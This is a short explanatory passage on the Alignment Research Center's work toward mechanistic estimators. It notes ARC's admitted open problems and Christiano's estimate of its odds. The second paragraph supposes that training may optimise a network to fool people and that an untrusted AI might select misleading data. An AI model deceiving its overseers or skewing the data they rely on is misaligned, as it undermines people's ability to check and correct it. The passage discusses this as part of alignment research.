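The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC still has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimators it seeks, and that it does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, estimates about a 10% chance that it will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

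Even a successful estimator would need data about the world. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, for example, so someone has to measure it. The *Mike's-Eye View* post accepts ordinary sampling for this purpose, arguing that training may have optimised a network to fool people but nothing has optimised nature to do so. That is a good reason to trust measurements people make themselves, but not data that an untrusted AI has selected.
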